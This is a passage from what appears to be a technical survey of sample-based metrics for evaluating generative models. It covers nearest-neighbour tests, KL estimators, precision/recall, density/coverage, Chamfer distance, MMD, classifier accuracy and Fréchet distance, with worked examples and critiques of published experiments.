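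This is manageable for grading a single model. Xu and colleagues needed about eight seconds for 2,000 images on a graphics card, and the network that computed the features took most of that time. It is more of a problem when comparing many new batches with the same reference data. *Trust The Typical* (2026) notes that each new batch changes the pool, so the neighbours have to be found again from scratch.

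### Power compared with other tests

The nearest-neighbour test can detect any difference between two densities if it has enough points, but it may need a great many. Chen gives a formula for the power of the test with $k = 1$ on Gaussian data in one dimension. By this formula, detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations with 90% probability, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, takes about 2.3 million points in total. A one-sided t-test, which compares only the means, needs about 3,400. Halving the shift multiplies the number of points needed by 16 for the nearest-neighbour test and by four for the t-test.

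This example unfairly favours the t-test, which can detect only a difference in means. Rolke (2025) made a broader comparison in *Power Studies For Two-sample Methods For Multivariate Data*, using simulated two- and five-dimensional data with many kinds of difference. The table gives each test's average power and how often it reached at least 90% of the best test's power.

| Test | Average power | Close to the best |
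|---|---|---|
| Energy test | 82.6% | 74% |
| Chi-square test with 5-by-5 bins | 80.8% | 44% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 63.2% | 30% |
| One nearest neighbour | 43.9% | 2% |

The energy test compares the distances between the two sets with the distances within each set. Aslan and Zech's version, which did best here, averages the logarithms of the distances. The chi-square test divides the plane into boxes and compares how many points each set has in each box, so Rolke could use it only in two dimensions.

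The test did much worse with one nearest neighbour than with five, which agrees with Kanekar's finding that more neighbours help. 1-NN accuracy, the version most familiar from work on GANs, is therefore a weak choice for detecting a difference. Rolke nevertheless includes the five-neighbour test in a shortlist of five tests, chosen so that at least one of them is close to the best in every case studied.

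The tests ranked differently when Rolke first sorted the two-dimensional data into 25 bins. The nearest-neighbour test then had an average power of 53.2%, compared with 26.5% for the energy test and 79.4% for the chi-square test. Rolke warns that the results depend heavily on the choice of bins, so they don't show that the nearest-neighbour test is better for discrete data in general.

Kanekar also included an energy test, which did poorly at detecting changes in the spread of 25-dimensional Gaussian data. That comparison wasn't fair, because Kanekar gave the energy test only 600 and 400 points to save computing time, while the nearest-neighbour test had 12,000 and 8,000. On the news articles, where both sets had 500 articles, the energy test was competitive.

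Neither study used images or generative models. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Lopez-Paz and Oquab used GANs to decide which of two variables causes the other. For each pair, they trained GANs to generate the second variable from the first and vice versa, then chose the direction whose samples were closer to the real data. They chose correctly for 82% of 99 pairs with known answers when they measured closeness with the nearest-neighbour classifier and trained 100 GANs per pair, compared with 73% for a neural-network classifier and 65% for MMD. With only 99 pairs, the nearest-neighbour classifier's lead over the neural network could be partly due to chance.

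No test in these studies was best for every kind of difference. Someone who knows which faults matter, such as a wrong mean or a missing group, will usually do better with a test designed to detect them. The nearest-neighbour test is more useful when the possible faults are unknown and there are many data points.

### Significance and the size of the difference

According to *A General Asymptotic Framework for Distribution-Free Graph-Based Two-Sample Tests* (2015), Schilling's test is consistent, meaning its power against any fixed difference approaches 100% as the sets grow. Consistency is desirable in a test, but it also means that every trained model fails given enough real and generated data.

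The arithmetic is simple in Lopez-Paz and Oquab's version of the test. Suppose a classifier tells real from generated points with an accuracy of 0.51, slightly better than guessing. The table gives the p-value for a measured accuracy of 0.51, and the probability of rejecting the model at the 5% level if the classifier's true accuracy is 0.51.

| Test points | p-value at 0.51 | Probability of rejection |
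|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 64% |
| 100,000 | 0.0000000001 | over 99.9% |

The model is the same in every row. A much worse model can also pass if the test set is small enough. If the classifier is right about 8 of 10 test points, its accuracy is 0.80, but the p-value is 0.055, so the test doesn't reject the model.

A p-value therefore can't rank models unless the sets are the same size, and with large sets it often can't rank them even then. At any ordinary significance level, the test with 4,000 points rejects all four GANs that Xu and colleagues compared, but their accuracies still range from 0.812 for the best to 0.920 for the worst. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also describe accuracy as having interpretable units, since it relates to the percentage of points that a classifier can tell apart.

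A significance test can still show whether there are enough data to draw a conclusion. If a model's accuracy is 0.52 with a p-value of 0.3, the model may be excellent, or the sets may be too small to reveal its faults. An error bar on the accuracy shows this more directly, and also shows how large the undetected difference could be.

The ordinary bootstrap is a poor way to get that error bar because it draws some points more than once. The copies become each other's nearest neighbours, at distance zero, which raises the same-sample proportion. Repeating the whole comparison with new generated samples and different held-out points is safer. Xu and colleagues ran most of their experiments five times with different random seeds. Comparing real data with other real data, as in the first row of their table, also gives a baseline that doesn't depend on any formula.

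The statistic can depend on the number of points. Suppose a model generates incomes correctly but rounds them to the nearest 1,000 euros. With 50 real and 50 generated incomes spread over 100,000 euros, neighbours are often hundreds of euros apart, so the rounding has little effect on which set a point's nearest neighbour comes from. With a million in each set, almost every generated income has an exact copy among the other generated incomes, and almost every real income has a real neighbour less than a euro away, so the accuracy is close to 1. Two models' scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same set sizes, the same $k$ and the same distance.

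## Scores built from distances to neighbours

The nearest-neighbour test uses only which set each neighbour comes from. In the eight-point example, the real points ran from 1.0 to 4.3 and the generated ones from 10.0 to 13.3, and the same-sample proportion was 1. Moving every generated point another 90 units away makes the model much worse, but the proportion is still 1. A score that uses the distances can reflect the change.

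### Estimating the KL divergence from samples

Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú (2009) used neighbour distances to estimate the KL divergence from samples alone. Given $n$ real points and $m$ generated points in $d$ dimensions, let $\varepsilon_i$ be the distance from each real point $x_i$ to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, and $\nu_i$ the distance to its $k$-th nearest generated point.

A ball of radius $\varepsilon_i$ around $x_i$ holds $k$ of the other $n-1$ real points, so its probability is about $k/(n-1)$. Dividing by the ball's volume gives an estimate of the real density at $x_i$, and the same reasoning with $\nu_i$ gives the model's density. Writing $c_d$ for the volume of a ball of radius 1,

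$$\hat p(x_i) = \frac{k}{(n-1)\,c_d\,\varepsilon_i^d}, \qquad \hat q(x_i) = \frac{k}{m\,c_d\,\nu_i^d}$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(p/q)$ over real data. In the ratio of the two estimates, $k$ and $c_d$ cancel, which leaves

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{\nu_i}{\varepsilon_i} + \ln\frac{m}{n-1}$$

For the eight points with $k = 1$, the real points are 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 from their nearest real neighbours and 9.0, 8.0, 6.9 and 5.7 from their nearest generated ones. The average log-ratio is 1.92, and adding ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29 gives an estimate of 2.21 nats. Moving the generated points 90 units further away raises the estimate to 4.80 nats.

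Average log-likelihood gives the KL divergence only up to an unknown constant, the entropy of the data. The nearest-neighbour statistic estimates the KL divergence itself, whose best value is 0. Like other two-sample statistics, it also works for a GAN. For a flow, subtracting this estimate from the average negative log-likelihood gives an estimate of the data's entropy.

The formula fails when values repeat. If 30% of a column's entries are exactly zero, each of those entries has a real neighbour at distance zero, so the log-ratio is infinite or undefined.

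De Simone and Jacques (2018), in *Guiding New Physics Searches with Unsupervised Learning*, turned the estimate into a two-sample test for comparing particle collisions with a simulation of known physics. They set the threshold by shuffling the labels, subtracted the mean of the shuffled values, and rejected if the result was far from zero in either direction. The estimate has some bias in finite samples, but shuffling reproduces that bias, so it doesn't cause false alarms. The bias matters more when someone reads the estimate as a KL divergence.

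### Bias in many dimensions

The derivation assumes that the density is constant within each ball. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, worked out how fast the resulting bias shrinks. If the distributions have sharp edges, many balls extend past the edge, and the bias shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$. For smooth distributions such as Gaussians, the bias comes from the tails, where points are far apart, and it shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/(d+2)}$. In simulations with uniform distributions in one, two and three dimensions, the measured exponents were 1.01, 0.51 and 0.34, close to the predicted 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

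At the rate for smooth distributions, halving the bias takes $2^{(d+2)/2}$ times as many points. That is 16 times as many for the six columns of the POWER table, and about six million times as many for the 43 columns of MINIBOONE. Zhao and Lai also proved that no other method can do much better in the worst case. Particular distributions can be easier, and for two Gaussians that differed only in variance, the bias shrank faster than the theory predicts. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) suggests using known structure in the data to reduce the effective number of dimensions. In its four-dimensional tests, the estimate was most reliable with $k = \sqrt{n}$.

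With image-sized data, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose the real data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the model's standard deviation is 10% too small in every dimension. The true KL divergence is about 37 nats. With 10,000 points in each set, a real point is typically about 75 from its nearest real neighbour but only 71.5 from its nearest generated one, because the generated points lie closer to the centre. The formula then gives about −150 nats. This error is visible because a KL divergence can't be negative, but an error of similar size could also give a bad model a plausible score.

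Isolated points cause a different problem, because a few long distances can dominate the average. In *Analysis of KNN Information Estimators for Smooth Distributions*, Zhao and Lai (2018) capped the distances used in the corresponding entropy estimate, with a limit that shrinks as the sample grows. They proved that without the cap, the estimate can fail to converge to the true entropy for some distributions.

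### Precision and recall

A KL divergence doesn't show whether a model produces unrealistic examples or leaves some kinds out. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2019) proposed two separate scores, precision for fidelity and recall for diversity. Both start by drawing a ball around every point, out to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set. The balls around the real points together approximate the region where real data occur, and the balls around the generated points do the same for the model. Writing $R$ and $G$ for these two regions, and $y_j$ for the generated points,

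$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[y_j \in R], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \in G]$$

Precision is the share of generated points that fall inside at least one ball around a real point, and it should drop when a model generates nonsense. Recall is the share of real points that fall inside at least one ball around a generated point, and it should drop when a model misses part of the data.

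Suppose four real points sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and $k = 1$. A model generates one point at the centre of the square and three others about a thousand units away. The ball around each real point has a radius of 1, so only the central point falls inside any of them, and precision is 0.25. But the three distant samples give the central point's own ball a radius of about a thousand, so it contains all four real points, and recall, the score for diversity, is a perfect 1.

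Outliers among the real images also inflate precision. A corrupted photograph far from all the others has a very large nearest-neighbour ball, and any generated image inside that ball counts as realistic, however poor it is.

### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed density and coverage to reduce this sensitivity to outliers. They also complained that precision and recall fail to recognise two identical distributions. Both of their scores use only the real balls. Let $B_i$ be the ball around the real point $x_i$:

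$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_j \in B_i], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{some } y_j \in B_i]$$

Density counts how many of the balls around real points contain each generated point. A real outlier's large ball adds only $1/k$ to a generated point's score, whereas precision would count any generated point inside that ball as fully realistic. Coverage is the share of balls around real points that contain at least one generated point, so generated outliers can't inflate it.

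Density and coverage both fail to detect the fault in the square example, where three of the four generated points are nonsense. The central point lies in all four real balls and the other three lie in none, so density is 4/4 = 1. Coverage is also 1 because every real ball contains the central point. Precision is the only one of the four scores below 1.

Reading these scores also requires knowing what a perfect model would get. For density that is about 1, although a model can score higher. For coverage it depends on $k$. If the distributions agree and the two sets are large and equal in size, each of a real point's neighbours in the pooled sample is real or generated with equal probability. Its ball contains no generated point only if the $k$ nearest are all real, so the expected coverage is

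$$1 - 2^{-k}$$

A perfect model's expected coverage is 0.5 for $k = 1$, 0.875 for $k = 3$ and 0.969 for $k = 5$, the $k$ that Naeem and colleagues chose. A coverage of 0.5 can therefore be ideal or poor depending on $k$, which is easy to leave out of a table.

### Alpha-precision and beta-recall

Precision treats every location inside the real region alike, so it can't tell whether generated points are spread out like the data or bunched in the middle. Alaa and colleagues (2022) replaced the many small balls with one large one whose size varies. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, give the definitions. Let $S_\alpha$ be the smallest ball that contains a share $\alpha$ of the real points, and let $P_\alpha$ be the share of generated points inside it. If the distributions agree, $P_\alpha = \alpha$ for every $\alpha$. The integrated score measures the departure from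 that line:

$$1 - 2\int_0^1 |P_\alpha - \alpha|\, d\alpha$$

The score is 0 if no generated point falls in any of the balls, because $P_\alpha$ is then always 0. It is also 0 if every generated point sits at the centre of the data, because $P_\alpha$ is then always 1, even though precision could be perfect.

Beta-recall takes the smallest ball that contains a share $\beta$ of the generated points. For each real point, it finds the nearest generated point inside that ball and checks whether that generated point is closer than the real point's $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Varying $\beta$ shows how much of the coverage comes from typical samples and how much relies on the model's most unusual ones.

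A single ball describes data with several clusters poorly, so Alaa and colleagues first train a network to map the data into a roughly ball-shaped cloud. The result depends on how that network was designed and trained.

### Two pentagons and Chamfer distance

In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) argue that the balls are too big. In their example, the real points are the five corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the middle. The generated points are the corners of a second pentagon, turned by 36 degrees and about 12% larger, plus one point in the middle. With $k = 1$, precision, recall and coverage are all 1, and density is 2.5. The Fréchet distance, which compares only means and covariances, is 0.

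The scores are perfect because neighbouring real corners are 1.18 apart, which sets the radius of the real balls, and each generated corner is 0.66 from the nearest real one. Counting neighbours does reveal a difference between the sets. Every point's nearest neighbour comes from the other set, so the same-sample proportion is 0, against an expected 0.45.

The result in this example is due more to the sparsity of the points than to the distributions. If these corners were the only possible data and we drew a thousand points from each set, every location would come up many times, so all the balls would shrink to a radius of zero and precision and recall would both be 0. But images in a space of a thousand features are always sparse, so the problem applies to them.

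Vashist and colleagues propose dropping the balls and averaging the distances between the sets. They call the result Chamfer distance, after a standard way to compare three-dimensional shapes:

$$\text{Chamfer-Fidelity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i \|y_j - x_i\|, \qquad \text{Chamfer-Coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \|x_i - y_j\|$$

Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from a generated point to the nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from a real point to the nearest generated one. Lower is better for both. A variant averages the distances to the $K$ nearest points. The pentagons score 0.72 for fidelity and 0.66 for coverage. Two small samples from the same distribution would also score above zero, so these values alone don't prove that the sets differ.

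### Adding noise to 5,000 images

To test the scores on photographs, Vashist and colleagues took 5,000 images from LAION, a large collection of web images. They made a distorted copy of each by compressing it with part of Stable Diffusion, adding noise to the compressed version and decoding the result. They used the originals as the real set and the copies as the generated set, with $k = 3$.

As the noise more than doubled, precision and recall stayed at 1.00, coverage fell to 0.99, and density fell from 1.21 to 1.18. Chamfer-Fidelity rose at every step, from 31.4 to 35.0. On ImageNet photographs, with features from a different network, the older scores changed a little more. Precision fell to 0.96, and density fell from 1.13 to 0.93.

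This is a weakness of the balls, since people could see the damage. But the generated images were copies of the reference images, so each started next to its original, well inside that image's ball. New photographs wouldn't score 1.00. With $k = 3$, their expected coverage is 0.875, and precision for new ImageNet photographs was 0.76 in another of the paper's experiments. The test shows that precision doesn't detect damage smaller than the usual gap between photographs, but not how the same damage would affect precision for new images.

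Chamfer distance also favours copies. On ImageNet, the most heavily distorted copies had a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.57. Undamaged photographs from outside the reference set had a worse score, 11.21, even though they had twice as many reference images to be close to. A model that reproduced its reference images badly would therefore score better than one that produced flawless new photographs.

### Adding more real photographs

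In another experiment, Vashist and colleagues replaced the generated images with real ImageNet photographs to simulate a perfect model. They kept the reference set at 10,000 photographs and increased the substitute set from 10,000 to 50,000, with $k = 1$. The table includes symmetric precision, a variant by Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023), which is the lower of ordinary precision and the share of generated points whose own ball contains a real point.

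| Photographs in place of generated images | Precision | Recall | Symmetric precision | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 10.59 | 10.57 |
| 30,000 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 10.60 | 9.90 |
| 50,000 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 10.61 | 9.56 |

Vashist and colleagues argue that a diversity score should improve as the set grows, because a larger set covers the data more densely. They attribute the flat recall to balls that were too large and already covered most of the space at 10,000 images.

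That explanation doesn't fit a recall of 0.50, which means that half of the real points are uncovered. A simpler explanation is that the balls shrink as the set grows. If the distributions agree, a real point falls inside a given generated ball with probability $k/m$. There are $m$ balls, so the point lies in $k$ of them on average, whatever the size of the set. Recall is the fraction of real points that lie in at least one ball, so it barely changes as the set grows.

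Whether this is a fault depends on whether the score is used to grade a model or a dataset. The distribution was the same in all three rows, so someone grading a model has good reason to prefer a score that doesn't improve just because the model generated more images. Someone grading a fixed synthetic dataset, for instance before releasing it to other researchers, may want a score that rewards having more images.

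Some scores built on balls also change with the number of generated images. Coverage, which the experiment left out, should be about $m/(n+m)$ for $k = 1$ and equal distributions, or 0.50, 0.75 and 0.83 for the three rows. Symmetric precision falls for a similar reason. Its expected value is about $n/(n+m)$, or 0.50, 0.25 and 0.17, exactly as in the table, so a perfect model scores lower when it generates more images.

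### How to read a Chamfer distance

The table also shows that real photographs scored about 10.6 against other real photographs, so a perfect model wouldn't have a Chamfer distance of 0. The scale depends on the network that computes the features. With one version of DINOv2, the same comparison gave about 32. A single Chamfer distance is as hard to interpret as a single log-likelihood unless there is a real-data baseline computed with the same features and set sizes.

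Chamfer distance also barely responds to repetition. With one neighbour, copying every generated image five times changes neither Chamfer score. In a test with three neighbours, Vashist and colleagues replaced 50,000 different photographs with five copies each of 10,000, and Chamfer-Coverage rose too little, from 10.09 to 10.53. Recall fell too far, from 0.71 to 0, because every generated image's third-nearest neighbour was then a copy of itself, so its ball had zero radius.

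The method also has advantages. It gives every image its own distance, so a researcher can look at the worst generated images and at the real ones a model misses. When real photographs from only 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes stood in for the generated set, Chamfer-Coverage rose from 10.09 to 12.99, while Chamfer-Fidelity stayed flat, as it should. The method took 4 seconds on two sets of 100,000 images, compared with 52 for precision and recall. It also gave more sensible rankings for some models. For IMM, a generator that can use one to eight steps, Chamfer-Coverage improved with every increase in steps, but recall was best at two.

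### Twelve scores and thirty criteria

Räisä and colleagues tested precision and recall, density and coverage, integrated alpha-precision and beta-recall, and three later pairs on simulated data for which the right answer was known. Each score faced 30 pass-or-fail criteria. Density did best and passed 18, and none of the other eleven passed more than 13. Precision passed 11 and recall 9. (Several criteria come from the same simulation, so these totals are only a rough guide.)

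All 12 scores failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. The identical dimensions contribute most of the distance between points and hide the difference in the remaining one. All 12 also failed to distinguish continuous numbers from rounded ones, mostly when the rounding was very fine. A table of patient records could easily contain both faults.

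The absolute values were also unreliable. In 64 dimensions, integrated alpha-precision reached only about 0.5 for two identical distributions, a value that indicated poor data in lower dimensions. Density rose to about 200 in some high-dimensional tests where the generated data were wrong.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current score can establish whether a model is good, as opposed to better than another. They accept that simulations are simpler than real data, but argue that a score that fails on simple cases is unlikely to work on complicated ones. They accept that an imperfect score can still be useful. They advise choosing scores that handle the faults likely to occur in a given application, computing several, and checking whether the size of the real dataset affects the result.

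### Clipping and one-to-one matching

In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025), Salvy, Talbot and Thirion tried to give the scores an absolute meaning, so that 0.8 would mean the generated set is as good as one in which 80% of the points are real and 20% are nonsense.

Clipped density limits each generated point's contribution to 1, so a point inside many real balls can't make up for a bad one elsewhere. It also caps every ball's radius at the median, which removes the huge balls around outliers. It then divides by the score that the real points get among themselves. In the square example, clipped density is 0.25, the correct share of good points.

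Clipped coverage counts the generated points in each real ball, divides by $k$, limits the result to 1 and averages over the balls. Salvy and colleagues calculated the expected average for a given share of bad points, assuming that bad points fall outside every real ball, and used the formula to rescale the score so that it changes linearly with that share. With $k = 1$, one generated point is enough for a ball to score 1, so the square still scores 1. They use $k = 5$, so a ball needs at least five generated points to score 1.

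One generated point can still cover many real ones. *CADMA* (2026) prevents this by pairing real points with generated points inside their balls, using each point at most once. The score is the largest fraction of real points that can be paired this way. In the square, the central point can be paired with only one corner, so the score is 0.25. Ordinary coverage is 0.75 higher, and the difference measures how thinly the model covers the regions it does reach. Another score counts the surplus generated points in regions where the model produces too many.

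The paper tested this on seven Gaussian clusters and on CIFAR-10, by moving generated points from most clusters or classes into one, or by replacing them with outliers. The correct coverage was known at every stage. Averaged over four tests, the error was 0.027 for *CADMA*, 0.035 for clipped coverage, 0.209 for ordinary coverage and 0.213 for recall. Most of the improvement therefore came from counting the points in each ball, which clipped coverage already does. One-to-one matching reduced the average error a little further, but did slightly worse than clipped coverage on one of the four tests.

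### One point at the centre of the data

In many dimensions, a model can score well on most of these measures by generating the same point every time. For example, suppose the real data are 10,000 points from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and the model's 10,000 samples all sit exactly at the centre. Each real point is about 55 from the centre but about 75 from its nearest real neighbour, so the centre lies inside every real point's nearest-neighbour ball.

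Precision, coverage, clipped density and clipped coverage are therefore all 1, and density is 10,000 divided by $k$. The *CADMA* score is also 1, because its one-to-one matching can pair any generated point with any real one. The collapsed model has a Chamfer-Fidelity of about 53 and a Chamfer-Coverage of about 55, both better than the score of about 75 that a perfect model would get on each.

Recall detects this fault because the generated balls have no size, which makes recall 0. Integrated alpha-precision is also 0 if it uses the original coordinates. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed had described a related problem for points on two nested spheres. Many scores detect that mismatch only if the generated sphere is the larger one, or only if it is the smaller. Their symmetric scores therefore take the lower of two opposite measurements, and they also give the collapsed model 0.

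Features of photographs form clusters and have far more structure than a Gaussian, so a single point wouldn't score as well on them. A model that generated the centre of each cluster might, just as the k-means centres got better Parzen window scores than real digits. The tests by Vashist and colleagues wouldn't have revealed this, because they used only real photographs and distorted copies of them, but their results for trained models contain a faint sign of it. With the same features and set sizes, images from iMF-XL/2, a one-step generator, had a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.50, slightly better than the 10.59 for real photographs. The gap is small enough to be chance, and even a real gap wouldn't be evidence that a model's images are more realistic than photographs.

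## Kernel, classifier and Fréchet statistics

Nearest-neighbour scores depend on the few points closest to each point. Four other common statistics compare the two sets as a whole: maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the accuracy of a trained classifier, the Fréchet distance and the sliced Wasserstein distance. Each reduces the comparison to a single number in a different way, so they miss different faults.

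### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD, which Gretton and colleagues set out as a two-sample test in 2012, needs a kernel. This is a function $k(x,y)$ that measures how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 once they are more than a few bandwidths $\sigma$ apart. For $n$ real points $x_i$ and $m$ generated points $y_j$,

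$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

The unbiased estimate of squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity among real points, plus the average similarity among generated points, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets, with similarity measured by a kernel. It is zero on average if the two distributions are the same.

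*A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) explains the role of the kernel with simpler examples. For single numbers and $k(x,y) = xy$, the formula estimates the squared difference between the two means. Adding $x^2y^2$ to the kernel means the statistic also compares the average squares, so it responds to a wrong variance too. A Gaussian kernel compares infinitely many such averages at once, and with unlimited data its MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal. The standard energy test is an MMD whose kernel comes from ordinary distances.

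With limited data, a Gaussian-kernel MMD can miss differences at scales far from its bandwidth $\sigma$. Every similarity is close to 0 if $\sigma$ is much smaller than the gaps between points, and close to 1 if it is much larger. Either way, the MMD is close to zero however bad the model is. A common remedy is to set $\sigma$ to the median distance between the pooled points.

### MMD and log-likelihood on the same tables

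Onken and colleagues compared OT-Flow with two earlier continuous flows, RNODE and FFJORD, on both log-likelihood and MMD. They used the four standard tabular datasets and BSDS300, a set of small patches from natural photographs, where each patch has 63 values. In the table below, the loss is the average negative log-likelihood on test data, in nats. The MMD compares the test data with 100,000 generated points and is in units of 0.00001. Lower is better for both, and every number is an average over three training runs.

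| Dataset | OT-Flow loss | RNODE loss | FFJORD loss | OT-Flow MMD | RNODE MMD | FFJORD MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | −0.30 | −0.39 | −0.37 | 4.68 | 5.64 | 4.34 |
| GAS | −9.20 | −11.10 | −10.69 | 24.7 | 8.03 | 10.2 |
| HEPMASS | 17.32 | 16.37 | 16.13 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| MINIBOONE | 10.55 | 10.65 | 10.57 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| BSDS300 | −154.20 | −129.75 | −133.94 | 42.4 | 1,640 | 652 |

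On GAS and BSDS300, loss and MMD ranked the three models in the same order. On POWER, RNODE had the best loss and the worst MMD. On HEPMASS, the losses differed by up to 1.19 nats, but the MMDs were identical to three digits.

Onken and colleagues argue against using the test loss to evaluate flows, mainly because solving the flow's equation with too few steps can produce a low but incorrect loss. In their example, an unnamed flow reached a loss of −0.64 on POWER, better than many leading models. However, two of the six columns clearly failed to map to Gaussian noise, the flow's samples had a poor MMD, and points that it mapped to noise and back did not return to where they started. They also point out that a flow can map data to noise accurately and still make errors in the reverse direction, which generates samples. They consider MMD a more impartial measure because it is not used in training.

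These are good reasons to check the solver, but the POWER example involves a miscalculated likelihood, so it doesn't show that an accurate one would be misleading. The reversal between RNODE and FFJORD on the same table is also weak evidence. Their MMDs differ by 1.30 units, while RNODE's MMD had a standard deviation of 1.34 across the three runs. Their losses differ by 0.02 nats, no more than the variation between runs. The agreement on BSDS300 is not very informative either, because Onken and colleagues stopped training RNODE and FFJORD before they had converged, and any reasonable score should rank a fully trained model above them.

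The identical MMDs probably reflect the kernel more than the models. Onken and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$ on every dataset, and their formula also compares each point with itself. Those comparisons always give a similarity of 1, so they add $1/n + 1/m$ to the score for samples of size $n$ and $m$. For MINIBOONE, with 3,648 test rows and 100,000 generated ones, that comes to 0.000284, which is the reported value, so all the other terms together round to zero.

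They would also round to zero for a perfect model, but these models were not perfect. The best flow of 2022 had a loss of 9.45 on MINIBOONE, more than a nat better than any of the three. More likely, the kernel was too narrow. If the 43 standardised columns were unrelated, two rows would typically be about 9.3 apart, and their similarity would be about $e^{-43}$, or $2 \times 10^{-19}$. Under that assumption, a model that generated only Gaussian noise could score 0.000284 even if the data had a different shape. The real columns are related, which brings rows closer together, but a bandwidth near the median distance would have made the test much better.

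### The accuracy of a trained classifier

A second approach is to train a classifier to tell real points from generated ones and measure its accuracy on points it hasn't seen. If $c(x)$ is the classifier's guess, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\Pr_{x \sim p}\big(c(x) = \text{real}\big) + \Pr_{x \sim q}\big(c(x) = \text{generated}\big)\Big]$$

An accuracy of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two sets completely. The 1-NN accuracy uses a classifier that gives each sample the label of its nearest neighbour. A neural network can learn more complicated boundaries.

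The best possible classifier always picks the distribution with the higher density, and its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\int \max\big(p(x), q(x)\big)\,dx$$

If a share $s$ of an otherwise perfect model's samples is static, this score is $(1+s)/2$. With 50% static it is 0.75, compared with a large-sample limit of 0.667 for the nearest-neighbour statistic. With 0.1% static it is 0.5005, so rare faults barely change this score either.

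A classifier can miss differences if it is too weak or has too little training data. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. The best possible classifier could distinguish the model's samples from the data with an accuracy of 0.65, but neural networks with too few training samples or too few hidden units scored about 0.5. Researchers can therefore get a good score for a generative model by putting little work into the classifier, so the score means little unless they describe the classifier.

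In many dimensions the opposite problem arises. If a model's mean is off by a quarter of a standard deviation in every dimension, the best possible classifier accuracy is 0.55 in one dimension, 0.89 in 100 and 0.99996 in 1,000. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian, and then a mixture of 20 Gaussians, to MNIST images of the handwritten digit 1. The mixture's digits looked better, but a classifier reached an accuracy of 1.0 against both models, so its accuracy couldn't rank them.

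### Classifiers and synthetic tables

For tables, the type of classifier determines which faults can be detected. A logistic regression classifies each row by a weighted sum of its raw columns. If every column has the right mean, the best weights with unlimited data are all zero, so the accuracy is 0.5 even if every correlation is wrong. A classifier built from decision trees can use interactions between columns, so it can detect wrong correlations.

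Trees also handle the zero-inflated columns that cause trouble for log-likelihood. Suppose 30% of a column's entries are exactly zero, and a model generates tiny non-zero amounts in their place. Two thresholds, one on each side of zero, are enough to identify these entries, and the best possible accuracy is 0.65. Moving the tiny amounts closer to zero doesn't improve this score, whereas it raises the log-likelihood without limit. (The accuracy improves only when the amounts round to exactly zero, which is when the fault has gone.)

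Evaluations of synthetic tables often use classifiers to measure how useful a table is for a particular task. This measure, called machine-learning accuracy, usually involves training a classifier on synthetic rows to predict one column, then testing it on real rows. A synthetic table can do well on it and still be easy to tell from the real one, for instance if the columns that don't help the prediction are wrong. In *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis*, Nasution, Eijkelboom and colleagues (2025) write that earlier studies of diffusion and flow-matching models for tables relied on measures such as machine-learning accuracy and the distance to the closest real record. They object that these measures may not match what statistical agencies need, take a lot of computation and can be hard for practitioners to interpret.

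### The Fréchet distance and FID

The Fréchet distance summarises each set by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then computes the distance between two Gaussians with those values:

$$\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

In one dimension, the squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussians is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. FID is the same distance computed on 2,048 features from Inception, a network trained to classify photographs.

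The Fréchet distance does not detect any difference that leaves the mean and covariance unchanged. In the earlier example with clusters around −5 and 5, the Gaussian with the highest likelihood has the same mean and variance as the data, so its Fréchet distance from the data is 0 even though most of its samples are unrealistic.

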